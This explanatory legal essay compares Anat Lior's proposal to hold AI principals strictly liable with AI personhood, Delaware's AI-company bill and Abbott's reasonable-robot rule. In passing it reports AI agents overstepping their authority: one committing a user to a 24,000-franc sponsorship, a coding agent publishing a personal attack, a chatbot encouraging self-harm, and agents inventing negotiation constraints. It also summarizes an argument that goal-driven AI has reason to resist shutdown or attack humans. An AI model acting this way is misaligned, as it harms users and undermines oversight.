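# Anat Lior's approach to AI liability compared with other proposals

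## Lior's argument that people answer for the AI they control

Tort law lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever is responsible for the injury. Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University, argues that when an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone, the people and companies who control it should pay for the harm, much as an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. In an interview for Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* (2025), she said that American law has no clear answer yet on who is liable, because the parties settle most of these disputes before a judge rules on them. She insisted that the technology itself cannot be liable, and that there is always a human behind it whom liability can motivate to reduce the risk.

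Lior's example of a mall's guard robot shows how the possible rules differ. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, the law review article where she makes her case at length, Lior (2020) simplifies a 2016 accident in which a 300-pound security robot ran over a toddler at a California shopping center. In her version, the robot runs over an infant while patrolling the parking lot. Under negligence, the child's family would have to show that the mall or the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not it was careless. Under product liability, which applies to makers and sellers, the family would need to prove that a defect in the robot caused the harm. If the guard had been a human employee who carelessly knocked the child down, the mall would owe compensation under respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), the rule that an employer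 is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Lior wants to apply this last rule to the robot.

### From empty pockets to strict liability

Lior argues that a court's award against an AI system would be worthless because the system owns nothing. Lawyers call a party in that position judgment-proof. Many human employees cannot pay large awards either, which is one reason respondeat superior exists. Lior also argues that the threat of a lawsuit cannot make a robot drive more carefully, and that the victim can do little to protect herself from the robot. The party in control can train the robot better, watch it more closely, insure against the damage, or use it less. That party is the principal, the person or company on whose behalf, and under whose control, an agent acts. Lior calls the AI an "agent" so that the principal can be held liable, and the label gives the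 AI no rights or duties.

Lior's next premise is that an AI system, unlike a human servant, has no affairs of its own. People build it to serve them, and it is an agent from the moment someone switches it on until someone switches it off. Lior calls this trait "mono-purpose". Agency law imposes duties of loyalty on human agents because they sometimes cheat their principals for private gain. She expects AI to err through excessive loyalty instead, by taking bizarre or extreme measures to finish a task. She cites an account of humanoid robots that, when asked to touch the left ear with the right hand, mostly tried to reach it through the head.

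Other scholars have compared AI to products, animals, slaves and children, and Lior considers each comparison. In her view, treating AI as a product puts too heavy a burden on victims. Software rarely departs from its intended design, and a safer alternative design is hard to prove when nobody can trace how the system reached its decision. A seller can also easily meet the duty to warn by attaching a long list of warnings. She says a victim who can prove a defect should still bring that claim, and may add one against the principal. The common law makes owners of wild animals strictly liable, and owners of domestic animals strictly liable once they know the animal is dangerous. But trainers have shaped every AI system to some task, so she sees no principled way to call one system wild and another tame. Animals, unlike AI systems, also have ends of their own. The slave comparison has an ugly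 history, and agency law can reach the same legal results without it. Children grow into independent adults, and their parents are known, whereas an AI system has no obvious guardian.

All of these comparisons, she concludes, reduce to a triangle of principal, agent and victim: something that cannot pay does the harm, and a human behind it has to. (She rejects as premature the further idea of making AI a legal person, that is, something the law allows to hold rights or duties in its own name.)

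The reduction supports Lior's conclusion that some human should answer for the AI, but not her conclusion that liability should be strict, because the rules behind the comparisons differ on what the victim must prove. Parents, for instance, are liable only for negligent supervision. Lior finds separate support for strict liability in the reasons for respondeat superior. Whoever hands risky work to a subordinate should in fairness bear its costs, and a principal who has to pay will choose, train and monitor its agents with more care. Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity someone carries on (the activity level), not just how carefully they do it. A mall has more reason to consider whether its robot needs to be in the parking lot on a crowded Saturday if it pays for every injury than if it pays only for those caused by carelessness.

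These reasons would hold even without the analogy between robots and servants. Lior partly admits this, writing that "there is something inherently false about this analogy" and that a reader who rejects it should still accept strict liability.

Some of her opponents would instead shield AI companies from liability while the technology matures. Congress did this for vaccine makers in 1986, when it limited their liability and set up a compensation fund. Lior replies that a fund may pay the injured but gives the maker no reason to improve the product. She adds that developers of self-driving cars have already had a grace period since Nevada began permitting road tests in 2011.

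### Finding the principal

Designers, programmers, trainers, owners and operators may all have contributed to an AI system. Lior considers two ways to decide which of them is the principal. Under Israel's agency statute, a court would ask who sent the agent on the particular mission. The American approach comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006 and that courts treat as authoritative. Under it, a court would look at the whole relationship and at who had control. Lior prefers the American approach because an AI system is always on duty, whereas a human agent may be sent on a single errand. The principal is then whoever is most able to monitor, supervise and guide the system. She calls this the "pressure point", where the threat of having to pay will do most to prevent harm.

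Lior refuses to name the responsible party in advance, because control varies from one deployment to the next and changes over time. Designers and trainers hold most of the control early in a system's development, and she expects owners and operators to gain more as use spreads. If a hacker seizes the system, the hacker is the principal for that occasion. Since the victim will seldom find the hacker, and the owner could hardly have stopped the attack, Lior turns to the designer, programmer or manufacturer. A statute that always held the manufacturer liable would make cases cheaper to decide, but a fixed rule like this would sometimes charge a party that could have done nothing to prevent the harm.

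Lior underestimates the cost of this flexibility. She claims that there are few candidates for liability, so choosing one should cost no more than trying a negligence case. She offers no evidence for this, and the factors she tells courts to weigh (involvement, supervision, monitoring, ability to direct) require much of the same testimony as a negligence trial.

Lior's rule for shared control reduces the problem. It makes all the principals jointly and severally liable because each had a role in what the AI did, so the victim may collect the full sum from any one of them and leave them to divide it. The statutes she cites give the rule limited support. The French and Louisiana provisions, for example, govern what joint principals owe their agent, not what they owe an injured stranger.

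In the robot case, Lior assumes that the mall owns and operates the robot and chooses its route. The mall is the principal because it sent the robot on patrol and can monitor it remotely. If the designer or programmer already knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software, the designer becomes a second principal, since the mall cannot repair the code. The two then share liability according to their ability to oversee the robot. But failing to repair a known defect looks much like negligence, so a family that wanted to hold the designer liable might still have to prove fault.

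Her other example is a hiring algorithm that recommends hiring from only one segment of the population. A tech company operates the algorithm without owning it, has some influence over what it optimizes, and follows its recommendations. Lior treats the company as the sole principal. It could not have predicted the discriminatory result, but it chose to act on it. If the designer had built the measures in and the company had merely applied them, the two would share responsibility. The example draws on Xerox, which she notes decided not to act on the discriminatory recommendations.

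### Whether a computer program can be an agent

The Restatement of American agency law directly contradicts Lior. In comment e to section 1.04, the American Law Institute wrote that a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent. It described programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so a malfunction, even an unanticipated one, has the same consequences for the user as a malfunction in any other instrument.

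Lior answers that the drafters wrote "at present" in 2006. AI now reaches decisions in ways that software then did not. She agrees that AI is an instrument people use but thinks it is more than that, and she wants the comment amended. The definition of agency also requires the agent's consent, which no machine can give. She responds by noting that the law sets few formal requirements for creating an agency, so the AI's existence and its tie to a principal should be enough.

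The reply is partly fair, because a Restatement is not a statute and courts can depart from it without waiting for an amendment. But under the comment, victims can still sue the user under the ordinary rules for tools, which usually require proof of carelessness or a defect. The dispute is over how much the victim must prove, and the fact that AI has grown more sophisticated does not settle it.

### Liability without an employee's wrong

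Respondeat superior poses a more serious difficulty because an employer's liability under the rule derives from the employee's. Lior quotes cases that show this, including *Convit v. Wilson* (2009), in which the District of Columbia's highest court described the agent's responsibility for "his own legally careless action" as passing to the principal. If a human guard takes every reasonable care and still collides with a child, the guard has committed no wrong, and the mall owes nothing under this rule. A robot owes no duty of care, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the mall would be liable under the rule.

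Lior answers the objection by reclassifying the principal's liability. Since the AI cannot be liable, she writes, the principal is "not vicariously liable but rather primarily liable", and the victim need not identify anyone else who did wrong. The distinction will matter to the principal, though not to the victim, because the principal has no agent from whom to recover the money and some insurance policies cover vicarious liability but exclude primary liability.

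Lior's argument works as a proposal for new law, but it does not follow from the old doctrine. It is also harsher, because a mall with a robot guard would be liable in cases where a mall with a careful human guard would not. Her points about incentives and activity levels may justify the harsher rule, but it is hard to reconcile with her later claim that existing tort doctrines can handle AI without being rewritten.

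Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest a different way to fill the gap. (Lior acknowledges Balkin's guidance on her 2020 article.) In a 2024 essay, they describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks of harm. Gervais and Nay report in *The Phantom Agent* that Ayres and Balkin see two basic strategies for dealing with entities that have no intentions: ascribe intentions to them, or hold actors to a standard of behavior, usually reasonableness. Such a standard would let a court find that the robot's driving fell short without looking for a state of mind. This approach still treats AI as a risky agent, but it leads back toward negligence, which Lior considers a poor fit for AI, at least for now.

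### Acts outside the task

Lior thinks a principal is responsible for everything its AI system does. Employers, by contrast, are liable for only some of what their employees do. If a delivery driver strays a few blocks to buy coffee, courts call it a detour and the employer usually remains liable, but if the driver abandons the route to spend the day at the beach, courts call it a frolic and the employer is not liable. Lior thinks this distinction should not apply to AI because an AI system has no private life.

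Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, restated the position and extended it to misaligned systems. She wrote that AI agents carry one or more purposes that their creators coded into them, and that they have "no frolics to engage in" even when they act out of line with the assigned task. She otherwise kept her 2020 account of respondeat superior, including its test of control and joint liability.

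The claim is harder to defend when Lior extends it. Earlier in the same essay, she defines alignment failures as cases in which the AI has different goals from those humans gave it. The Restatement's test for conduct outside employment also depends on whether the employee meant to serve any purpose of the employer. An AI system with no private purposes could still do something that serves none of its principal's purposes, but Lior assumes without argument that a system lacking the former serves the latter.

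Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a Stanford paper on liability for AI agents, recounts a March 2026 *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman. He asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

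Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, who agrees to deliver a result, chooses the methods, and does not usually make the client liable for them. Yao does not call this a frolic, since the agent was still pursuing Heyneman's goal, though by a means he had never approved. Under this comparison, responsibility would tend to fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent make financial commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. A user who had knowingly granted blanket authority to make payments might share responsibility.

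Yao's example of a frolic is a companion chatbot that drifts over long conversations into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself, a scenario drawn from lawsuits against Character Technologies. No chain of steps in the log connects the user's requests to the harmful content. Yao holds that the user bears no responsibility and that the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. Yao places another 2026 incident partly in this category. In February a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. The operator had told the agent to fix bugs and blog, and had not reviewed the post.

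Yao cites Lior's 2024 essay on foreseeability but does not discuss her claim about frolics. Their positions often lead to the same defendant. Under Lior's test of control, the developer of the drifting chatbot would very likely be the principal, since nobody else could have corrected the drift. They differ on the user's liability. Yao's rule releases the user when the agent acts on its own, while Lior would ask how much the user could have monitored and guided it, and might hold user and developer liable together.

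The Davos case also weakens Lior's 2020 reasons for classing AI as a servant. She relied on the principal's control over the work and had in mind systems built for a single task, whereas Heyneman chose only the goal.

Gervais and Nay offer some evidence on how often AI agents abandon their task. They asked an agent to program a small server and disrupted its work with missing components, permission errors and corrupted settings. Over fifty trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never substituted a different goal. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software license, agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. The agents in these tests misbehaved in order to achieve the assigned goal, which fits Lior's picture of excessive loyalty. But the tests are weak evidence about a chatbot that talks to one person for months. The tasks were short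 and had clear goals, and an AI coding tool designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human steering.

Gervais and Nay also support the agency approach more generally. They want courts to treat AI systems as agents without personhood and to attribute their conduct to human principals, partly through respondeat superior. They argue that greater autonomy should shift more risk to the principal, because whoever delegates discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it. A company that gives its agent broad standing instructions widens the "scope of employment" and so increases its own exposure to liability. But they keep scope as a limit, which Lior in effect abolishes. Yao notes that under California's AB 316, approved in October 2025, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomous operation alone as a defense. The statute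 does not settle how developers and users should divide the loss.

### Many controllers

Cheong, Hua and colleagues criticize Lior most directly. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, they name her among the scholars who apply respondeat superior to AI and conclude that the doctrine "does not fit". Courts decide whether an act fell within the scope of employment by looking at human failings, such as drunkenness, fatigue or a personal motive. Drunkenness on the job, for example, can fall within the scope of a sailor's employment but outside a truck driver's. AI has no such failings, so courts have nothing to apply the test to. Lior instead concludes from the same fact that every act by an AI is within scope. Her reading protects victims better, but it amounts to dropping the test.

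Their other, more serious objection is that agency law presumes one principal and one agent, whereas a model's trainer, its host, the application developer, the tool providers and the user all shape what an AI agent does, and their interests conflict. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Lior set aside the duty of loyalty, arguing that AI has no interests of its own to put first. In that study, however, the competing interest was a company's, and it is hard to say that an agent has a single purpose when it serves a seller while advising a buyer.

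Lior reasonably proposes joint and several liability when more than one party controls an AI. Cheong and colleagues worry that this could hold contributors liable who had little practical control. Lior's test is meant to prevent that, but it depends on evidence of who steered the system, which Cheong and colleagues point out that outsiders seldom have. Without internal logs or the developer's instructions, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a harmful output came from poor testing, knowing recklessness or a deliberate trade-off.

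Their position is closer to Lior's than the title of their paper suggests. They write that the intuition behind respondeat superior is sound and that liability should sit with whoever is best placed to manage the risk. To do this, they would apply strict liability to defined categories of harm and shift the burden of proof onto defendants who control the evidence. Shifting the burden could also help under Lior's test, since a family suing over the guard robot could not know before the lawsuit whether the designer had already heard about the fault.

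## Proposals to make the AI itself a legal person

Some scholars and legislators have considered making the AI system itself the defendant. The law would then have to treat it as a legal person, as it already treats companies. "AI personhood" can mean at least three things. Under one proposal, victims could sue an AI and collect from a fund or insurance policy held in its name. Under another, an AI would run a company, and the company would be the legal person. A third would give AI systems rights, such as the right to own property.

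### An AI with its own fund

The European Parliament brought the first idea to wide attention. In a resolution of February 2017, it asked the European Commission to study several ways of paying for harm done by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Lior points out that the Parliament favored none of these options and mentioned only obligations for robots, not rights. More than 150 experts still signed an open letter against electronic personhood, and the Commission left it out of its AI strategy in April 2018. In October 2020, the Parliament resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality.

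David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested in *Machines Without Principals* (2014) that a driverless car could be treated as a legal person and required to carry insurance. He wanted strict liability for accidents that nobody can explain, where the victim can prove neither carelessness nor a defect, and he saw this as one way to impose it. Unlike Lior, he thought a fully autonomous car might no longer be anyone's agent.

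Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the general case for treating artificial agents as legal persons in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Lior quotes their view that doing so is "a matter of decision rather than discovery", so the question is whether it would be useful. They distinguished dependent legal personality, in which others act for the entity as they do for a child or a company, from the independent personality of a human adult. They expected AI to receive only the dependent kind until it became highly autonomous, and they did not recommend personhood for the systems of their time.

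A robot with its own fund has a Roman precedent, which Lior takes from the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo. A master could set aside a sum, called the peculium, for a slave to trade with, and the master's liability for the slave's business was generally limited to that sum. Lior replies that the peculium adds nothing to agency law. But an employer under respondeat superior has no such limit and owes the full damages.

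### A company that an AI runs

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 and 2015 that American business law might already allow software to control a company. A person would form a limited liability company (LLC) and sign an operating agreement that commits the company to follow the software's decisions. The founder would then transfer assets to the company and resign as its only member. The software would have no legal status, but the company it controlled could own property, sign contracts and be sued. The resignation is the doubtful step, because many statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override that rule.

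Delaware is considering a supervised version in which a human or a conventional company remains the owner. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) support it in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, arguing that a legal form gives victims "a defined target" for damages, and that without one the activity will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. John Nay, who wrote *The Phantom Agent* with Gervais, runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes an existing experiment, a San Francisco store where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, manages stock and hires employees.

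The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June 2, would create an "artificial intelligence company" with a single owner and an AI agent as manager. A court would presume that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. This matches the strategy of ascribing intentions that Ayres and Balkin describe.

The draft came after Lior's articles, but it would block the claim she proposes. If the company was adequately capitalized when the harmful act occurred, an owner would not be liable merely because the company was the owner's instrument, or "under principles of agency law". The first exclusion covers the Restatement's view of programs as tools, and the second covers Lior's view of them as agents. Owners would still be liable for their own wrongdoing. They would also lose this protection if they used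 the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, or let it do business that they should have known was outside its stated purpose.

How much this protects an owner depends on the funding rules, which are hard to reconcile. The company's assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that much in cash. The owner must provide the initial money and add more whenever the company falls short, and creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose a company with $1 million causes $10 million of injuries. On one reading, the victims can collect only what the company has, because it had enough capital when the accident happened. On another, the award leaves the company short of capital, so the victims can make the owner supply the rest. A court would have to choose between these readings, and the second would remove most of the owner's protection.

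Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature as of November 19, 2026. If lawmakers pass it, the test program will end after 30 months. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

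### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have a different aim in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They ask how people could live alongside AI systems that match human abilities but pursue goals that people do not share.

1. The law now treats an AI as property. People may switch it off, retrain it or take whatever it produces, so an AI with its own goals has a reason to stop them. People, in turn, have a reason to fear it.
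2. Each side can leave the other alone or try to disable it permanently. Whatever the other side does, attacking first is the better choice. Both therefore attack, although both would have preferred peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
3. Promises do not help, because the AI cannot enforce them. People could accept its work and then refuse to pay.
4. A right to make contracts would let the AI enforce a bargain. It would also need a right to own property, or people could confiscate its payment, and a right to sue those who damage what it owns.
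5. The two sides could then make many small trades. An attack would forfeit the gains from all future trades, so peace becomes the better choice for both as long as those gains exceed what an attack would win.

Salib and Goldstein argue that not every right would suffice. A right against needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would not create the trade their argument depends on.

The fifth step is the weakest because a sufficiently powerful AI might be able to seize more than it could ever earn by trading, and the law could not then give it enough incentive to stay peaceful. Property rights could also help it become that powerful. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that almost any rights for AI, including the right to operate through machine-run companies, would disempower humans step by step. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*,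 take this danger seriously but note that a powerful enough AI might accumulate wealth without any legal status.

The same rights could make an AI worth suing. Alexander and Caviola suggest that an AI with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so a court could deter it by threatening to take away those resources. If they are right, Lior's claim that a lawsuit cannot make a machine more careful would no longer hold. They concede that nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would change an AI's behavior, and they think today's language models probably should not be legal persons.

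### Lior's three objections

Lior's first objection is that AI systems, being neither humans nor companies, "have no pockets from which to pay", as she put it in 2024. But a new company has no money either until someone invests in it. The objection would be much weaker if legislators required every AI to have a fund or an insurance policy, as they could.

The money would still have to come from the AI's makers, owners or users, who might pass the cost on to customers. People therefore pay under either system, but a fund may limit how much. The 2017 resolution suggested that manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to a compensation fund might have limited liability in return. An owner who has paid a fixed sum into a fund has less reason to prevent accidents that would cost more than the fund holds.

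In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant agreed that the law could make an AI a legal person, but they opposed doing so, largely because they thought people would use it to shield themselves from liability. One of their examples is the International Tin Council, a body that governments set up to stabilize the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and in 1989 Britain's highest court held that its creditors could not recover the debts from the member states.

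Lior's comparison with companies supports their warning better than it supports her argument. She writes that when a company is insolvent, the sanction falls on its shareholders, but shareholders ordinarily lose only what they invested, and courts make them pay more only in exceptional cases. If AI systems became legal persons on the same terms as companies, many victims would be unable to recover damages from the people behind them.

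*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how a company might try to shift liability to its AI. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount after traveling. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

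Lior cites the decision as an example of a tribunal holding the company responsible rather than its AI. It supports her view of who should answer for an AI, but not her case for strict liability, because the tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. The chatbot had no fund or insurance policy, so the case did not test the proposals that would provide one.

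Her second objection is that AI systems depend on an owner, operator, designer, trainer or programmer when they make decisions. But elsewhere in the same 2020 article, she describes AI as proactive and writes that there is "a low level of human intervention" in its decisions. Dependence does show that someone else had a chance to prevent the harm, which is a reason to make that person pay. It does not rule out legal personhood, since a company is a legal person and can decide only through others.

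Third, Lior argues that duties tend to bring rights with them. If an AI must pay for the damage it does, it seems reasonable that people should pay for damaging the AI. She is partly right, because an AI cannot pay damages from its own fund unless the law lets it own the fund. But legislators can let an AI hold money without giving it a right to vote or a right not to be switched off. The history of companies gives her worry some support, since American courts have gradually extended constitutional protections to them, including, in 2010, protection for political spending.

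### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood without waiting for these questions to arise in court. Alexander and Caviola counted bills against it in 12 states since 2022, and four had become law by September 2026, in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026). The Tennessee law excludes artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. It became Public Chapter 781 on April 28, 2026, according to FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation.

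Other states have considered similar measures. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Oklahoma was not among the four states with a law in September. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri as pending in June. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them any form of legal personhood. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September that would prevent AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability.

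Liability is one motive for these measures. The Oklahoma sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", which is also Lior's concern. Some other sponsors have given religious reasons, and the earliest bills mainly targeted legal rights for animals and nature. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was pending in June.

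The enacted laws change little for now, because AI systems already had no legal rights or duties. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI personhood later. Alexander and Caviola note that the bans do not address whether something that is not a person may run a company, although newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AI from corporate office. This gap matters for Delaware's plan, because a person injured in Idaho by a Delaware AI company might still have to sue one managed by an AI. Under the Delaware draft, Delaware law would govern whether the company's owner must pay.

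### When Lior would reconsider

Lior's rejection is less absolute than these bans. In 2020 she called AI personhood "premature" and wrote that there might be a future in which AI systems "can and should be treated as equals to humans", though she thought it far off. In 2024 she allowed that courts might develop new doctrines, including AI personhood, as AI advanced. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, also opposes making AI a legal person, but he argues in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) that the law should not treat an AI's behavior differently from a person's when they do the same work.

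The change Lior seems to have in mind is greater independence from the people who build and run AI systems. She does not say how much would be enough, and independence would answer only one of her three objections. A fully independent AI could still be unable to pay, and its duties might still bring rights that people did not intend to grant. Her condition is also hard to reconcile with her reasons for holding principals liable, because the people behind an AI would have less control over it by the time she would consider making the AI itself liable. If they could still choose whether to release it, they would still be the people most easily influenced by the threat of liability.

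## What an injured person must prove under Lior, Abbott and EU law

Under Lior's rule, the family of the child whom the guard robot ran over would have to prove that the robot caused the injury and that the mall controlled it. Under Ryan Abbott's proposal, once the supplier had shown that its robots are safer than people, the family would also have to prove that the robot behaved worse than a reasonable guard. European Union (EU) law requires proof that the product was defective, but directs courts to presume a defect in several situations.

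### Abbott's reasonable computer

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) started from a difference in how American law treats people and machines. When a human driver hits someone, the victim must prove carelessness. When a self-driving car hits someone, Abbott wrote, its manufacturer and retailer are probably strictly liable, and they pass the cost of that liability on in the price. A business choosing between a person and a machine that otherwise cost the same would therefore prefer the person, even if the machine were safer.

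Abbott illustrated the harm this preference could do with two vehicles. A human driver causes one death per 100 million miles, and a computer causes one per billion miles. If each drives ten billion miles, 110 people die. Making the computer ten times safer lowers the total only to 101, but replacing the human driver with a second original computer lowers it to 20. Abbott concluded that once machines are safer than people, bringing them into use matters more than perfecting them.

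Abbott's proposal covers only machines that do a task a person could have done. If a badly built crane tips over onto a passerby, the manufacturer stays strictly liable. If an unmanned crane drops a steel frame in the wrong place, the computer has made a mistake a human operator could make, and Abbott would apply a negligence standard. The supplier would first have to prove that the computer is probably safer, on average, than a person. The court would then compare what the computer did with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of how well the computer was designed. The supplier would pay any damages.

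Two years before Lior's article, Abbott considered a rule much like hers, which would make a machine's owner liable the way an employer is. He rejected it because owners may be the most likely victims and manufacturers are best placed to improve safety. The first reason applies better to a car, whose owner usually sits inside it, than to a mall's machine.

At a later stage, the machine would set the standard for people. Abbott imagines a child who runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car traveling at 40 miles per hour. If an automated car would have stopped in 100 feet, a human driver who hits the child would be liable, even if no reasonable human could have stopped. The victim would have to show that using a machine was practicable, so a driver would not be liable for failing to buy a million-dollar car. Abbott notes that courts already treat clumsy people this way. Since *Vaughan v. Menlove*,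 an 1837 English case, they have expected ordinary prudence even from defendants incapable of it. Abbott (2020) again argued that strict liability holds back safer machines, in *Reasonable Robots*, a chapter of his book *The Reasonable Robot*.

### Human guards and robot guards compared

In an invented example, a mall needs a million hours of patrols and each injury costs $100,000. Human guards would injure ten people, three of them through negligence. Robots would injure four, one of them through conduct below the standard of a reasonable guard.

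| Guards and rule | Injuries | Injuries compensated | Damages | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human guards, respondeat superior | 10 | 3 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Robots, strict liability | 4 | 4 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Robots, Abbott's rule | 4 | 1 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

The robots prevent six injuries, yet under strict liability they cost $100,000 more in damages than the human guards do. Under Abbott's rule they cost $200,000 less.

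The deterrent effect on a real mall is less clear. The extra $100,000 comes to ten cents per patrol hour, so a difference between wages and the price of robots could easily outweigh it. Abbott accepts that liability is only one factor in such decisions. The penalty also disappears once robots cause fewer than three injuries, so it affects only machines that are safer than people by a limited margin.

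The example also assumes that strict liability covers all four injuries. Lior's rule would cover them because it requires no defect. Product liability requires one, and Lior thinks victims will struggle to prove defects in AI. If she is right, current American law deters safer robots less than Abbott believes, and her rule would deter them more than current law does.

Under Lior's strict liability rule, the mall would pay for all the injuries the robots cause but only three of the ten the guards cause, which is awkward because she compares the robot to an employee. She could reply with her 2020 argument about activity levels. Suppose the robot patrols are worth $250,000 to the mall after all costs except damages, and they cause $400,000 of harm. The mall would run them under Abbott's rule but cancel them under strict liability.

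But the same argument applies to human guards, who do $1 million of harm in the example while the mall pays for less than a third of it. The argument supports making employers strictly liable for both human and robot guards, which would make robots much cheaper than humans. It does not justify a harsher rule for robots, which are the safer guards. Abbott's later stage would narrow the gap between the two rules by increasing liability for human guards, since an employer would have to pay whenever a robot would have avoided the injury that its human guard caused.

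### Lior's objection to negligence

Lior has a separate reason for treating AI differently, which is that nobody yet knows enough about its risks to say what reasonable care would be. American courts often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the likelihood of the harm multiplied by its size:

B < P × L

B is the burden (or cost) of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the loss. Suppose a second sensor for the guard robot costs $2,000 and would prevent a $100,000 injury. Leaving out the sensor is careless if the chance of that injury is 5 percent, because the expected loss is $5,000, but not if the chance is 1 percent, because the expected loss is then only $1,000. In her 2024 essay, Lior argued that there is no agreement on any of the three quantities for AI, which makes negligence "extremely difficult"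 to apply, though not impossible.

Abbott's rule avoids part of this problem. A court does not have to work out the cost of a second sensor, or how the software reached its decision, if it can ask whether a human guard would have seen the child and stopped. But the missing figures matter again when the supplier tries to prove that its machine is safer than a person. Abbott's evidence on this point was weak. He cited one death in about 130 million miles on Tesla's Autopilot, against about one per 100 million miles for human drivers. One death is too few to establish a rate, and Tesla said the driver should have stayed alert.

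Abbott plans for mistaken forecasts. If a supplier predicts one death per 200 million miles but its cars cause one per 50 million, courts would return to strict liability. Because the supplier has the burden of proof, uncertainty about the risk would also leave strict liability in place, which is the result Lior wants for now.

Lior expects the law to move eventually toward negligence for AI, "if and when it becomes safe enough". She says tort law tends to start with strict liability for a new technology and shift to negligence or safe harbors (protections for defendants who meet set conditions) as people learn more about the risks. Unlike Abbott, she does not specify how safe a machine must be or who must prove it. The history is also less regular than she suggests. Abbott recounts that American courts began to allow negligence claims against manufacturers widely after *MacPherson v. Buick*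 in 1916, and that strict liability for defective products spread only after a California decision in 1963.

Under strict liability, victims would still have to prove causation, which normally includes showing that the harm was foreseeable. A company might argue that nobody could have predicted exactly how its AI went wrong. Lior would have courts ask instead whether the general type of harm was foreseeable. She argues that AI companies release their systems knowing that these systems may pursue goals nobody gave them.

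### A duty to warn

Lior already relies on fault for one kind of case. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) proposed that AI companies that learn a user may be dangerous should have a duty to protect or warn people. The model is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in which California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's identifiable potential victims.

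Lior's main example is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people and herself. OpenAI had suspended the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its staff considered alerting the authorities but decided that the conversations did not meet the company's threshold. Lior thinks a court could treat such a failure as negligence. She wants the duty to stay narrow and cover mainly conversations that automated systems have flagged, because even therapists predict violence poorly and a broad duty would encourage surveillance. A broad duty might also tempt companies to stop monitoring so that they could say they did not know.

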